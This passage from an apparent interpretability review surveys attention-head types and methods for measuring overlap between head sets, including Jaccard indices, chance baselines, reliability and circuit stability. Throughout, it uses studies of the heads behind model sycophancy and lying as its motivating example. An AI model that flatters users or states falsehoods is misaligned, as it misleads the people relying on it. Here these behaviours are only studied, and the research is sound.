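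Researchers measure this on meaningless text, so that a head gets no credit for knowing which words usually go together. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, take 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ and repeat them as $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. They then add up the attention that a head pays from each repeated token to the token that came next the first time:

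$$S_I(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

They average the result over 1,000 random sequences and rescale it to between 0 and 1. Crosbie and Shutova report in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more on a similar test, and that some reach 0.98.

This score measures only where a head attends. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also scores heads on copying. Heads that attended to the right place were more likely to copy as well, so many later studies use the attention score alone.

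According to Yin and Steinhardt, Olsson's team worked mainly with small models that had one to three layers and no MLPs. Induction heads appeared during training just as the models became better at predicting the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and removing the heads weakened this advantage. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), Bansal and colleagues studied a much larger model, OPT-66B. They found that the heads that mattered for tasks with examples in the prompt tended to have higher induction scores than those that mattered without examples. These results made induction heads the standard explanation of in-context learning for some years, although predicting late tokens is a different skill from learning a task from ten examples, and the OPT-66B result is only a correlation.

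### Retrieval heads

An induction head needs a repeated token to match, but a model answering a question about a long document has to find a passage that may share few words with the question. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) draws this distinction and warns that induction heads and retrieval heads are not necessarily the same.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for retrieval heads with needle-in-a-haystack prompts. They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long and unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token belongs to the needle and the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the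 needle. With $k$ for the needle's tokens and $g_h$ for the tokens credited to head $h$,

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths.

A head counted as a retrieval head if its average retrieval score exceeded 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads qualified, in models from four families, while 45% to 73% never copied anything. Because the cutoff is low, the group includes both strong and weak heads. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads copied at least one needle token in every test, while weaker heads responded only to certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park".

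This score does not test cause and effect, so Wu and colleagues also masked heads. When they masked the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model they tested scored below 50 on needle prompts. Masking the same number of random heads lowered scores much less. One masked model gave the fluent but wrong answer that the best thing to do was to go to the beach. When they masked only the strongest heads, the model often recovered part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park.

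Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on more realistic questions. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, it reduced the score for answering questions about recent news articles by as much as 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect. Masking retrieval heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning, because the model missed details in the question. But neither kind of masking made much difference when the model answered exam questions directly, without writing out its reasoning, which shows that the masking did not impair the model in general.

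These heads keep an answer faithful to a document, whether or not the document is right, so "factuality" in the paper's title means faithfulness to the document rather than truth. A TruthfulQA question comes with no document, so a model could need quite different heads to answer it truthfully.

Retrieval heads stay largely the same after further training. Scores in a base model and its fine-tuned versions correlated above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between model families, where head numbers don't correspond. The choice of test may affect which heads are identified more than further training does. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) describes a newer method, QRHead, that selects heads by their query-aware attention on realistic tasks instead of by copying, so two lists of "retrieval heads" may not contain the same kind of head.

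### Function vectors

Copying cannot explain how a model learns to give antonyms from examples, because the right answer usually isn't in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether some heads carry a representation of the task itself.

Todd and colleagues collected many prompts that list pairs of opposites, such as big and small or hot and cold, and end with a word whose opposite is left blank, such as "early". They recorded each head's output at the last token and averaged it across the prompts, giving $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ for head $h$ and task $t$. Because the words vary from prompt to prompt, the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common, which is the request for an antonym.

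Next they shuffled the labels, so that big might go with dry and hot with small. The examples no longer show a consistent task, and the model gives less probability to "late". They then replaced one head's output with its stored average and measured how much of that probability came back:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(h) = p\big(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t}\big) - p\big(y \mid \tilde{p}\big)$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer, and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. This is activation patching with an average in place of a single activation. Averaging the effect over many prompts and tasks gives each head one score, and the heads with the highest scores are the function-vector heads. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues kept the top 10 of 448. The sum of the chosen heads' averages is the function vector:

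$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model can make it perform the task without any examples. Across six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation, the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples, and from 39.1% to 90.8% on prompts with shuffled labels. In Llama 2 70B, a vector built from 100 heads raised accuracy without examples from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could already answer when given ten correct examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

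The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with an antonym, but did so 67.7% of the time with the vector added. With the vector, it also produced antonyms 52.7% of the time after a sentence that introduced the word's synonym. Because the vector can override the prompt, its success, like other steering results, is weak evidence about what the heads normally do.

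The vector's effect also depends on other heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Gemma 2-2B with abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Without examples, adding a function vector raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. When nine heads that normally read out the answer were ablated, accuracy with the same vector was only 13%. The paper calls these nine "retrieval heads", although it does not select them with needle-in-a-haystack prompts.

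Which heads are identified depends partly on how researchers rank them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares ways of selecting ten function-vector heads from the 208 in Gemma-2-2B. Two of the rankings share only five or six heads, though two random sets of ten would share about 0.5 on average. Ranking by the raw size of a head's output worked badly, because some heads write large vectors for reasons unrelated to the task. On the country-to-capital task, the vector built from the heads it selected failed completely.

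Which heads are identified also depends on the tasks used to find them. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies an unusual task, off-by-one addition, in which the model must learn from examples to add one to each sum. The heads that write the extra "+1" do not overlap with the function-vector heads found by Todd and colleagues' method. A list of heads averaged over familiar tasks therefore misses some heads that can carry a task.

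### Do induction heads and function-vector heads coincide?

Todd and colleagues noticed that the heads they had identified mostly attended to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would, but that some did not show this pattern on other repeated text. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models (seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B). They scored every head for induction, using the random sequences described above, and for its function-vector effect, averaged over many tasks, and then looked at the overlap between the top 2% on each score.

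In seven of the 12 models, the two lists had no heads in common. In the other five, they shared between 5% and 15% of their heads, compared with an average of 2% for two random lists of the same length. Each list contains the top 2% of a model's heads. That is 20 heads in a model with 1,024, so 5% is one shared head and 15% is three. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, has only 48 heads, so each of its lists has one head. Sharing no heads is not strong evidence that the two sets are separate, since two random lists of 20 would share none about two times in three.

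The rankings show an overlap between function-vector heads and induction heads that is not visible in the short lists. In most of the models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked equally high on the function-vector score. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two sets are distinct but that the scores correlate. Their data support the correlation more firmly than the distinctness, which depends on the cutoff used to define the sets.

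This correlation makes simple ablations misleading. Yin and Steinhardt removed the top 1% to 20% of heads in each ranking. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples more than removing induction heads did. But removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and the gap between the function-vector and induction ablations closed as they removed more heads. One reason is that the two sets of removed heads overlapped more as they grew.

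They therefore repeated the experiment, leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads intact when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The gap grew with model size. The two sets mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, but function-vector heads mattered far more in the largest models, which had about 7 billion parameters. To prevent the selection from favoring one set, they scored the function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured the loss of accuracy on 19 others.

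Yin and Steinhardt got a different result with the older measure of in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of ordinary text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Earlier researchers may therefore have been right about induction heads, because they were measuring a different ability that they also called in-context learning.

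Excluding shared heads from the ablation would be just as useful for comparing refusal heads with sycophancy heads. If ablating one set affects both behaviors, the cause may be a few heads that belong to both lists, and repeating the ablation with those heads left intact would test this. However, excluding only the top 2% of heads on the other list still allows heads just below the cutoff to be ablated, so the remaining effect may not come from one function alone.

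Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training, using eight saved checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the final function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

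One explanation is that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model develop the more general function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. This fits the timing, but some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so not all of them began as induction heads. Alternatively, these heads may still perform induction alongside something else, and have lower induction scores only because they now attend to more varied things. Yin and Steinhardt favor the first explanation because ablating function-vector heads without notable induction scores still has a large effect. They propose suppressing induction heads during training to test whether function-vector heads can develop without them.

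The answer also depends on how broadly one defines induction. The random-token test finds heads that match literal tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies other heads by their ability to copy concepts that span several tokens. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue an abstract pattern whatever tokens fill it, and concludes that their outputs can be thought of as function vectors. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* cites a correlation of 0.82 between symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads. So function-vector heads overlap little with heads that copy literal tokens, but they may be largely the same as heads that perform induction over abstract variables.

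### Recognizing a task and learning it

To label film reviews, someone has to know that the allowed answers are "positive" and "negative", and which one fits each review. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) call the first "task recognition" and the second "task learning", and look for separate heads for each.

Every token has an unembedding vector $u_y$, which the model compares with the final residual stream to score that token as the next word. The vectors for the allowed labels span a small subspace. If $P$ projects onto that subspace and $a_h$ is the head's output at the last token, the two scores are

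$$\mathrm{TR}(h) = \lVert P a_h \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TL}(h) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y}\; a_h \cdot (u_y - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a_h \rVert}$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $y'$ runs over the wrong ones. A task-recognition head writes strongly toward the labels as a group. A task-learning head writes toward the correct label and away from the others, relative to how much it writes about labels at all. Because of this division, a head can get a high task-learning score while writing very little. The formulas therefore push the two lists apart to some extent, and the low overlap that Yang and colleagues find between them is weaker evidence than their ablations.

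In Llama-3-8B, across seven classification datasets, ablating the top 3% of task-recognition heads reduced the share of replies that were an allowed label, correct or not, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the top task-learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but reduced accuracy by about 30%, so the model usually still gave an allowed label but chose the wrong one more often.

Yang and colleagues then changed the prompts. When they scrambled the letters of the example reviews, leaving nothing to learn from them, ablating task-learning heads had little effect, but ablating task-recognition heads remained very damaging. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", ablating task-recognition heads had little effect. They take this as further evidence that the two functions are independent. The result with arbitrary labels also suggests that the task-recognition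 heads they identified are tied to the original label words, since ablating heads that recognized any set of labels should have reduced performance here too.

Induction heads overlapped with task-recognition heads well above chance, and much more than with task-learning heads. The top 10% of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20% in the task-recognition ranking but only the top 50% for task learning. Ablating induction heads greatly reduced accuracy, mainly because the model stopped giving allowed labels. This result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads hardly mattered in larger models. As Yang and colleagues point out, removing the top induction heads also removes high-ranking task-recognition heads, which is the problem that exclusion was designed to solve.

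Which heads best carry a task also depends on the type of answer. On classification, adding the summed outputs of task-recognition heads to a prompt without examples restored most of the accuracy. When the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment, task-learning heads worked better. Refusals and apologies, like film reviews, are open-ended and have no short list of allowed labels to recognize, so lists of heads from classification tasks may be a poor guide to them.

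*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces the learning step in more detail in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Its prompts label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". About twenty middle-layer heads, called writers, record the class of each example sentence at the label token that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety upper-layer heads, called readers, compare its class with the stored classes and copy the matching label. The readers act like induction heads that match meanings instead of repeated tokens, so a test on random tokens might miss them.

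To check this, Gao and Gao replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class. This reduced the model's preference for the right label by 2.87 nats (a log-probability unit; 2 nats is a factor of about seven). Transferring only the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.35 nats of the drop. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the preference by only 0.08 nats, so the model was using the class and not the wording.

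When no label has appeared twice, the reader heads attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. Wu and colleagues saw something similar in retrieval heads when a model made up an answer. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to some token even when there is nothing relevant to copy. A head can therefore be essential to a behavior on some prompts and contribute nothing useful on others.

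Too many heads are involved for a short list to cover. Qwen3-4B, one of the three models, has 1,152 heads, so a top-2% list would hold 23 and leave out most of the readers. No single head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, and ablating six named writers did no more harm than ablating six random heads from the same layers.

Some of the heads involved reduce the model's preference for the right answer. About two dozen "brake" heads suppress the label that appeared most recently, and removing them nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label but also biased it toward the latest one. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) likewise sorts the heads in three Pythia models into writers and cancellers. The score that Huang and colleagues used for refusal is unsigned, so it would not separate the two kinds.

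### Tasks given by examples and by instructions

A model should give the same answer whether a user shows it several countries with their capitals or tells it to map a country to its capital. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same heads carry the task in both cases.

They adapted the function-vector method to instructions. Since an instruction has no labels to shuffle, they replaced it with one of three uninformative texts: random tokens to which the model assigns about equal probability, an unrelated passage of real text, or an instruction for another task. Then, as before, they patched in each head's average output from prompts with the real instruction and ranked the heads by how far this restored the right answer. The resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without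 instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

Most of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt were specific to that kind. The two lists shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, both before and after instruction training. This is well above the 0.6 and 0.4 heads that random lists would share on average. The shared heads did not always write the same vectors for both kinds of prompt, and their vectors were more similar in later layers than in earlier ones.

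Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt, either instructions or examples, and taking those heads' average outputs from the other kind. Choosing heads with instructions and taking their outputs from examples usually worked better than the reverse. The instruction heads seem to play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main example heads seem to contribute less to following instructions. Vectors made from the lowest-scoring heads did not help at all, so the effect depends on which heads are chosen.

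Adding both vectors usually gave better results than adding either one alone, as one would expect if they carried different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from adding a larger vector.

Instruction training seems to add a new mechanism for following instructions while leaving the mechanism for learning from examples in place. In OLMo-2-7B, which has public checkpoints from each training stage, the vectors from instructions improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, while the vectors from examples already worked in the base model. Gao and Gao also found that the heads that carried label retrieval in the base model still did so after instruction tuning. The refusal and sycophancy studies mostly use chat models and requests in ordinary language, without worked examples. A comparison that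 identified in-context-learning heads only from prompts with examples could therefore miss heads that refusal and sycophancy share with instruction following.

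## How is the overlap of two head sets measured?

Davidson and colleagues' two top-20 lists for Llama-3.2-3B shared seven heads. Whether seven is a lot depends on how many heads the model has, which layers the lists come from, and how many heads appear on nearly every list. It also depends on how much either list would change if someone remade it with new prompts.

### Four measures

Write $A$ and $B$ for two lists of $K$ heads, chosen from the $N$ heads of one model. The shared fraction $f$ divides the number of common heads by $K$. The Jaccard index $J$ divides it by the number of heads that appear on at least one list. The ratio to chance $R$ divides it by the number that two random lists would share on average:

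$$f = \frac{|A \cap B|}{K}, \qquad J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{f}{2 - f}, \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap B|}{K^2/N}$$

For Davidson's seven shared heads, $f$ is 0.35 and $J$ is 7/33, or 0.21. The model has 672 heads, so $R$ is about 12. In Llama-3.1-8B the two lists shared only four heads, so $f$ drops to 0.20. But $R$ is still about 10, because that model has 1,024 heads and random lists would share fewer of them.

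The Jaccard index also works for lists of different lengths, but its maximum is then below 1. For lists of 10 and 28 heads, the maximum is about 0.36, which occurs when all 10 heads are on the longer list.

The ratio to chance cannot exceed $N/K$. Pandey sets $K$ to the square root of $N$, rounded up, so the overlap expected by chance is always about one head. The maximum ratio is then about 14 in a model with 208 heads and 71 in a model with 5,120, so perfect agreement scores about five times as high in the larger model. For this reason, he also reports the shared fraction.

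Rank correlation needs no cutoff. One ranks all $N$ heads by each score and computes Spearman's coefficient from $d_h$, the difference between head $h$'s two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_h d_h^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

This uses all the data, but most heads barely matter for either behavior, and their order can dominate the result. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found this problem when comparing two fast approximations of activation patching. Over all the connections in GPT-2 small, the older approximation's ranking was closer to that of real patching. The newer one matched real patching better on roughly the top 50 connections and was better at finding those that reproduce the model's behavior. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) adds a compromise called rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top of each list.

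### Chance overlap

The formula $K^2/N$ is easy to derive. If list $B$ is random, each head on list $A$ has a probability of $K/N$ of also being on $B$. There are $K$ such heads, so the expected number of matches is $K \times K/N$. The probability of exactly $k$ matches follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{K-k}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

The p-value is the probability that random lists would overlap at least as much as the observed lists. It is the sum of the probabilities of getting the observed number of matches and each larger number.

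In an invented example, a model has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, and two lists of 32 heads share six. Random lists of that size would share one head on average, and six or more only about 0.03% of the time. But if both lists lie entirely within the same eight layers, which contain 256 heads, random lists drawn from those layers would share $32^2/256 = 4$ heads on average, and six or more about 19% of the time. Sharing six heads is then weak evidence that the two lists have more in common than their range of layers.

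A fairer baseline therefore keeps the number of heads that each list has in each layer. One shuffles the head labels within every layer, counts the matches, and repeats this thousands of times. If the lists have $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$, which has $n_\ell$ heads in total, the average number of matches is

$$\sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell\, b_\ell}{n_\ell}$$

With four heads from each list in each of the eight layers, this gives $8 \times (4 \times 4/32) = 4$, as before.

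Pandey ran 10,000 such shuffles in each of eight models, and the overlap between sycophancy and lying remained significant in all of them ($p < 10^{-4}$). However, he still divides by the unrestricted $K^2/N$ to get the ratios printed beside these results, so a ratio of 50 in that table does not show how much of the overlap comes from the layers alone.

Sometimes layer depth clearly cannot explain an overlap. Yang and colleagues found that task-recognition heads generally lie deeper in the network than induction heads, while task-learning heads often lie at similar depths to induction heads. If depth caused the overlap, induction heads should overlap most with task-learning heads, but in every model tested they overlapped most with task-recognition heads.

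### Heads that matter for almost any task

Some heads do work that many prompts require, such as detecting a repeated word or copying a chosen word into the answer. These heads will appear on many lists, so the lists for two behaviors can overlap well above chance without any special connection between the behaviors.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) studies head overlap between two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. In one task, indirect object identification, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert, then says that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model should supply "Matthew". In the other, Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects with their colors and asks for the color of one.

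Path patching showed that the model handles both tasks in similar steps. Early heads detect the repeated name or object, middle heads pass that information on, and later "mover" heads copy a word into the answer. The middle heads have different effects, steering the movers away from the repeated name in the indirect-object task and toward the object the question is about in the color task.

Merullo and colleagues report that the tasks share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. They also report four heads that only the first task uses and three that only the second uses. This implies that 32 counts every head on at least one list, so 78% would be a Jaccard index. The shared fraction would be about 88%.

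They also have better evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap. GPT-2 Medium answers 49.6% of the color questions correctly. When they adjusted the four missing heads to act as they do in the first task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads responded as expected from the first task's mechanism.

For comparison, they traced two less related tasks. One is giving a plausible end year for a war that began in, say, 1732. Of the 18 components used in this task, three (17%) are also used in the indirect object task and four (22%) in Colored Objects. Half of the 18 are MLPs, which play almost no part in the other tasks. Among the nine heads alone, the shares are 33% and 44%. The other task is naming a country's capital, and four of its seven heads are also used in both of the original tasks. These numbers are small, but random lists of this size would share less than one head.

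Two tasks with little in common can therefore share a third to a half of the heads on the shorter list. An overlap between refusal and sycophancy would have to be clearly higher than that to be evidence of anything specific to those two behaviors.

The control tasks also have to use the same model and the same $K$. Pandey reports overlaps of four to seven times chance for his sentiment and topic controls. Seven times chance is half the maximum in his smallest model but a tenth in his largest.

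The hypergeometric test compares a single overlap with chance, so it cannot test whether one overlap is larger than another. *Rewired or Gated?* notes that its own p-values do not test whether one model family has a larger overlap than another. One way to test a difference is to redraw the prompts many times, recompute both overlaps each time, and count how often the overlap of interest is larger than the control.

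### What raises or lowers the figure

Longer lists share more heads. Two random lists of $K$ heads from a model with $N$ heads share, on average, a fraction $K/N$ of their heads, which reaches 100% when both lists contain the whole model. Pandey tried six values of $K$ from 5 to 50 in ten models and found significant overlap between sycophancy and lying at every value. That rules out a lucky choice of $K$ as the explanation, but the size of the overlap still depends on $K$.

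Comparing very short lists of top heads can miss a real similarity. Merullo and colleagues compared the top ten heads for their two main tasks in larger models, and found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, four of the top ten heads for the indirect-object task acted as movers on both tasks, and a fifth suppressed the word it attended to on both. They suggest that larger models have more ways to do the same computation, so different heads can rank highest.

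When researchers rank heads by write norm, heads with large outputs raise the overlap. In Gemma-3-27B, outputs in the first layer are about 100 times as large as those in other layers. Pandey's lists for this model shared 8 of 15 heads, about 70 times the overlap expected by chance, but the top heads wrote in nearly unrelated directions for the two behaviors (an average cosine of 0.06). He left the model out of his head-by-head analysis.

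He also compared the shared heads with random heads whose output matrices were equally large. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the shared heads changed the model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing by 0.45, compared with 0.31 for the size-matched heads and 0.01 for ordinary random heads. Most of the effect in that model may therefore have come from choosing heads with large output matrices, but in Llama-3.3-70B the shared heads had 27 times the effect of the size-matched ones.

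Overlap can also come from the prompts. If both sets of prompts ask about the capital of Australia, heads that recall this fact may rank highly for both behaviors. Using different facts for each behavior solves this, but similar answer formats are harder to avoid. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no", and acknowledges that the shared heads might combine evidence or only help to produce the answer. The same doubt applies to Pandey's work, since his sycophancy prompts ask whether the user's answer is correct and his lying prompts ask whether a statement is true.

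The selection method can affect the overlap even more than the prompts do. In Llama-3.1-8B, Pandey's two lists share 21 of 32 heads when he ranks by write norm but only 3 of 15 when he ranks by activation patching.

### How noise limits the overlap

Two lists cannot agree with each other much better than each agrees with itself. Suppose that a head's measured score is its true effect plus random error. The reliability $r$ of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between heads. To estimate it, one splits the prompts into two halves, scores every head on each half, and correlates the results. If the errors for the two behaviors are independent, then

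$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

If the reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.6, for example, even two identical behaviors would show a correlation of only about 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.4 would then suggest a true correlation of about 0.73.

*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) makes this its first check. It treats effects with a reliability of at least 0.6 as reliable and those below 0.3 as unresolvable. If an effect is unresolvable, its low correlation with another measure is no evidence that the two are unrelated. The paper also warns that the ceiling is approximate, because each half contains only half the prompts. Scores based on all the prompts are more reliable than the split suggests, so the true ceiling is somewhat higher.

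Errors in the lists also limit how much they can overlap. If each list recovers 75% of the truly most important heads, with independent mistakes, two lists for the same behavior would share only about $0.75^2$, or 56%, of their heads. In practice, lists for two different behaviors can therefore overlap only about as much as each list overlaps with a second list for its own behavior, made from fresh prompts.

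In Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey's sycophancy lists from two sets of trivia questions share 61 of 72 heads, and his lying lists share 57. Sycophancy and lying share 51 heads, which is therefore closer to the practical maximum than the fraction 51/72 suggests. The head scores from the two question sets correlate at about 0.99, even though 15% to 21% of the heads on each list change.

Such changes often happen near the cutoff, where a little noise can swap two heads with almost equal scores. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) split data on 94 patients in half 200 times and ranked 1,600 heads on each half. The top eight heads from one half carried 83% to 100% of the importance of the other half's top eight, depending on the ranking method, so the heads that changed places mattered about equally.

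Researchers have tried different ways to handle unstable head ranks. *HydraHead* (2026) finds that individual ranks are noisy even when the selected set is robust, and combines the heads found by five related tests. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which studies image models, includes a component only if it is selected often enough across many random variations of the data. The resulting sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.97 between runs with different random seeds. A rule like this would suit a comparison of refusal and sycophancy heads, but the lists would differ in length.

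### Resampling and rephrasing

Most direct tests of stability deal with circuits rather than lists of heads. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them, called edges, that carry out a task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) extracted circuits for simple language tasks from GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, changing the data each time.

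Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were least stable under bootstrap resampling, which redraws the same number of prompts with replacement, so some prompts repeat and others drop out. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.56 means that about 72% of each circuit is shared. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

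Part of this instability comes from the model itself. In exact measurements on GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With a fast approximation, the variation often exceeded the average effect.

Changing the analysis could alter the circuit almost completely. For indirect objects in the instruction-tuned Llama, one pair of methods gave circuits of nine and six edges that shared only one edge, a Jaccard index of 0.07. With circuits this small, one more or one fewer shared edge would change the index greatly.

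*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that some of the instability under resampling is avoidable. Its improved scoring method produced circuits at least as stable as the standard method's, and often more stable. The researchers are more pessimistic about instability under rephrasing. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between them.

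This may not contradict the 0.80 for paraphrases, because the two studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a dataset before extracting each circuit, and they did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. Averaging can produce a stable circuit that mixes several template-specific ones. A list of refusal heads might likewise be stable for direct requests but miss the heads that matter when a user hides the same request in a story.

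None of this makes the selected components arbitrary. When *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis in several defensible ways, the selected circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The paper tested only one model and one task.

Lists of heads are less specific than circuits and probably more stable, because a model has far fewer heads than edges. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 32,491 edges. When Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks in that model, every pair had a Jaccard index of at least 0.25 for components, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 for edges.

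### Why overlap does not establish a common mechanism

Even a large and stable overlap leaves open whether the shared heads do the same job. Hanna and colleagues tested this with a property called faithfulness. They keep a circuit running normally and give every edge outside it the value that it has on a corrupted prompt, which calls for a different answer. If $m$ is the resulting performance, and $b$ and $b'$ are the whole model's performance on the normal and corrupted prompts, then

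$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

A score near one means the circuit alone reproduces the behavior. Running one task's circuit on another task's prompts shows whether it can also do the second task.

Overlap and this cross-task faithfulness were strongly correlated across tasks (0.86 for components), but much of the correlation came from pairs of circuits that shared almost nothing or almost everything. For pairs in between, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. For example, the circuit for naming a city's country and the circuit for naming a category, such as gems for diamonds, had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, while the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. A symmetric measure of overlap cannot show this difference. Measuring the share of one circuit that the other contains helped in some cases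 but overestimated similarity in others.

A few missing parts can matter more than all the shared ones. One automatically found circuit for identifying indirect objects contained at least 90% of the components in the circuit researchers had traced by hand, yet its faithfulness was zero. A circuit for verb agreement failed largely because it lacked a single edge, from the input to the first MLP.

A list of heads contains less information than a circuit because it leaves out the edges between components. Refusal and sycophancy could use the same 20 heads connected to different MLPs.

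### What a sound comparison needs

A team comparing refusal with sycophancy should rank the heads for both behaviors in the same model, using the same method and several values of $K$. The two sets of prompts should cover different subjects, and each should use several templates. The team should publish every head's score so others can apply their own cutoffs. If the team ranks heads by write norm, it should repeat the ranking with patching, at least in a small model.

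The overlap should then be compared with three reference points: the average overlap after shuffling heads within layers, each behavior's overlap with unrelated tasks such as sentiment, and each list's overlap with a second version made from fresh prompts. The last two mark the range in which a result could be meaningful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sycophancy shares 12 of 32 heads with sentiment and 26 with its own second version. Sharing 14 with refusal would then be unremarkable, but sharing 24 would be striking.

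Finally, the team should ablate the heads selected for each behavior and measure the effect on both behaviors, then repeat the test without ablating the shared heads. As a control, it should also ablate random heads from the same layers, since ablating any late head may do some damage. *Rewired or Gated?* ran this kind of control for heads that favor information in the prompt. Ablating the selected heads changed its behavioral score by −0.31 to −0.83, while ablating random sets from the same half of the network changed it by −0.03 to +0.02 on average.

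## Do sycophancy and truthfulness use the same heads?

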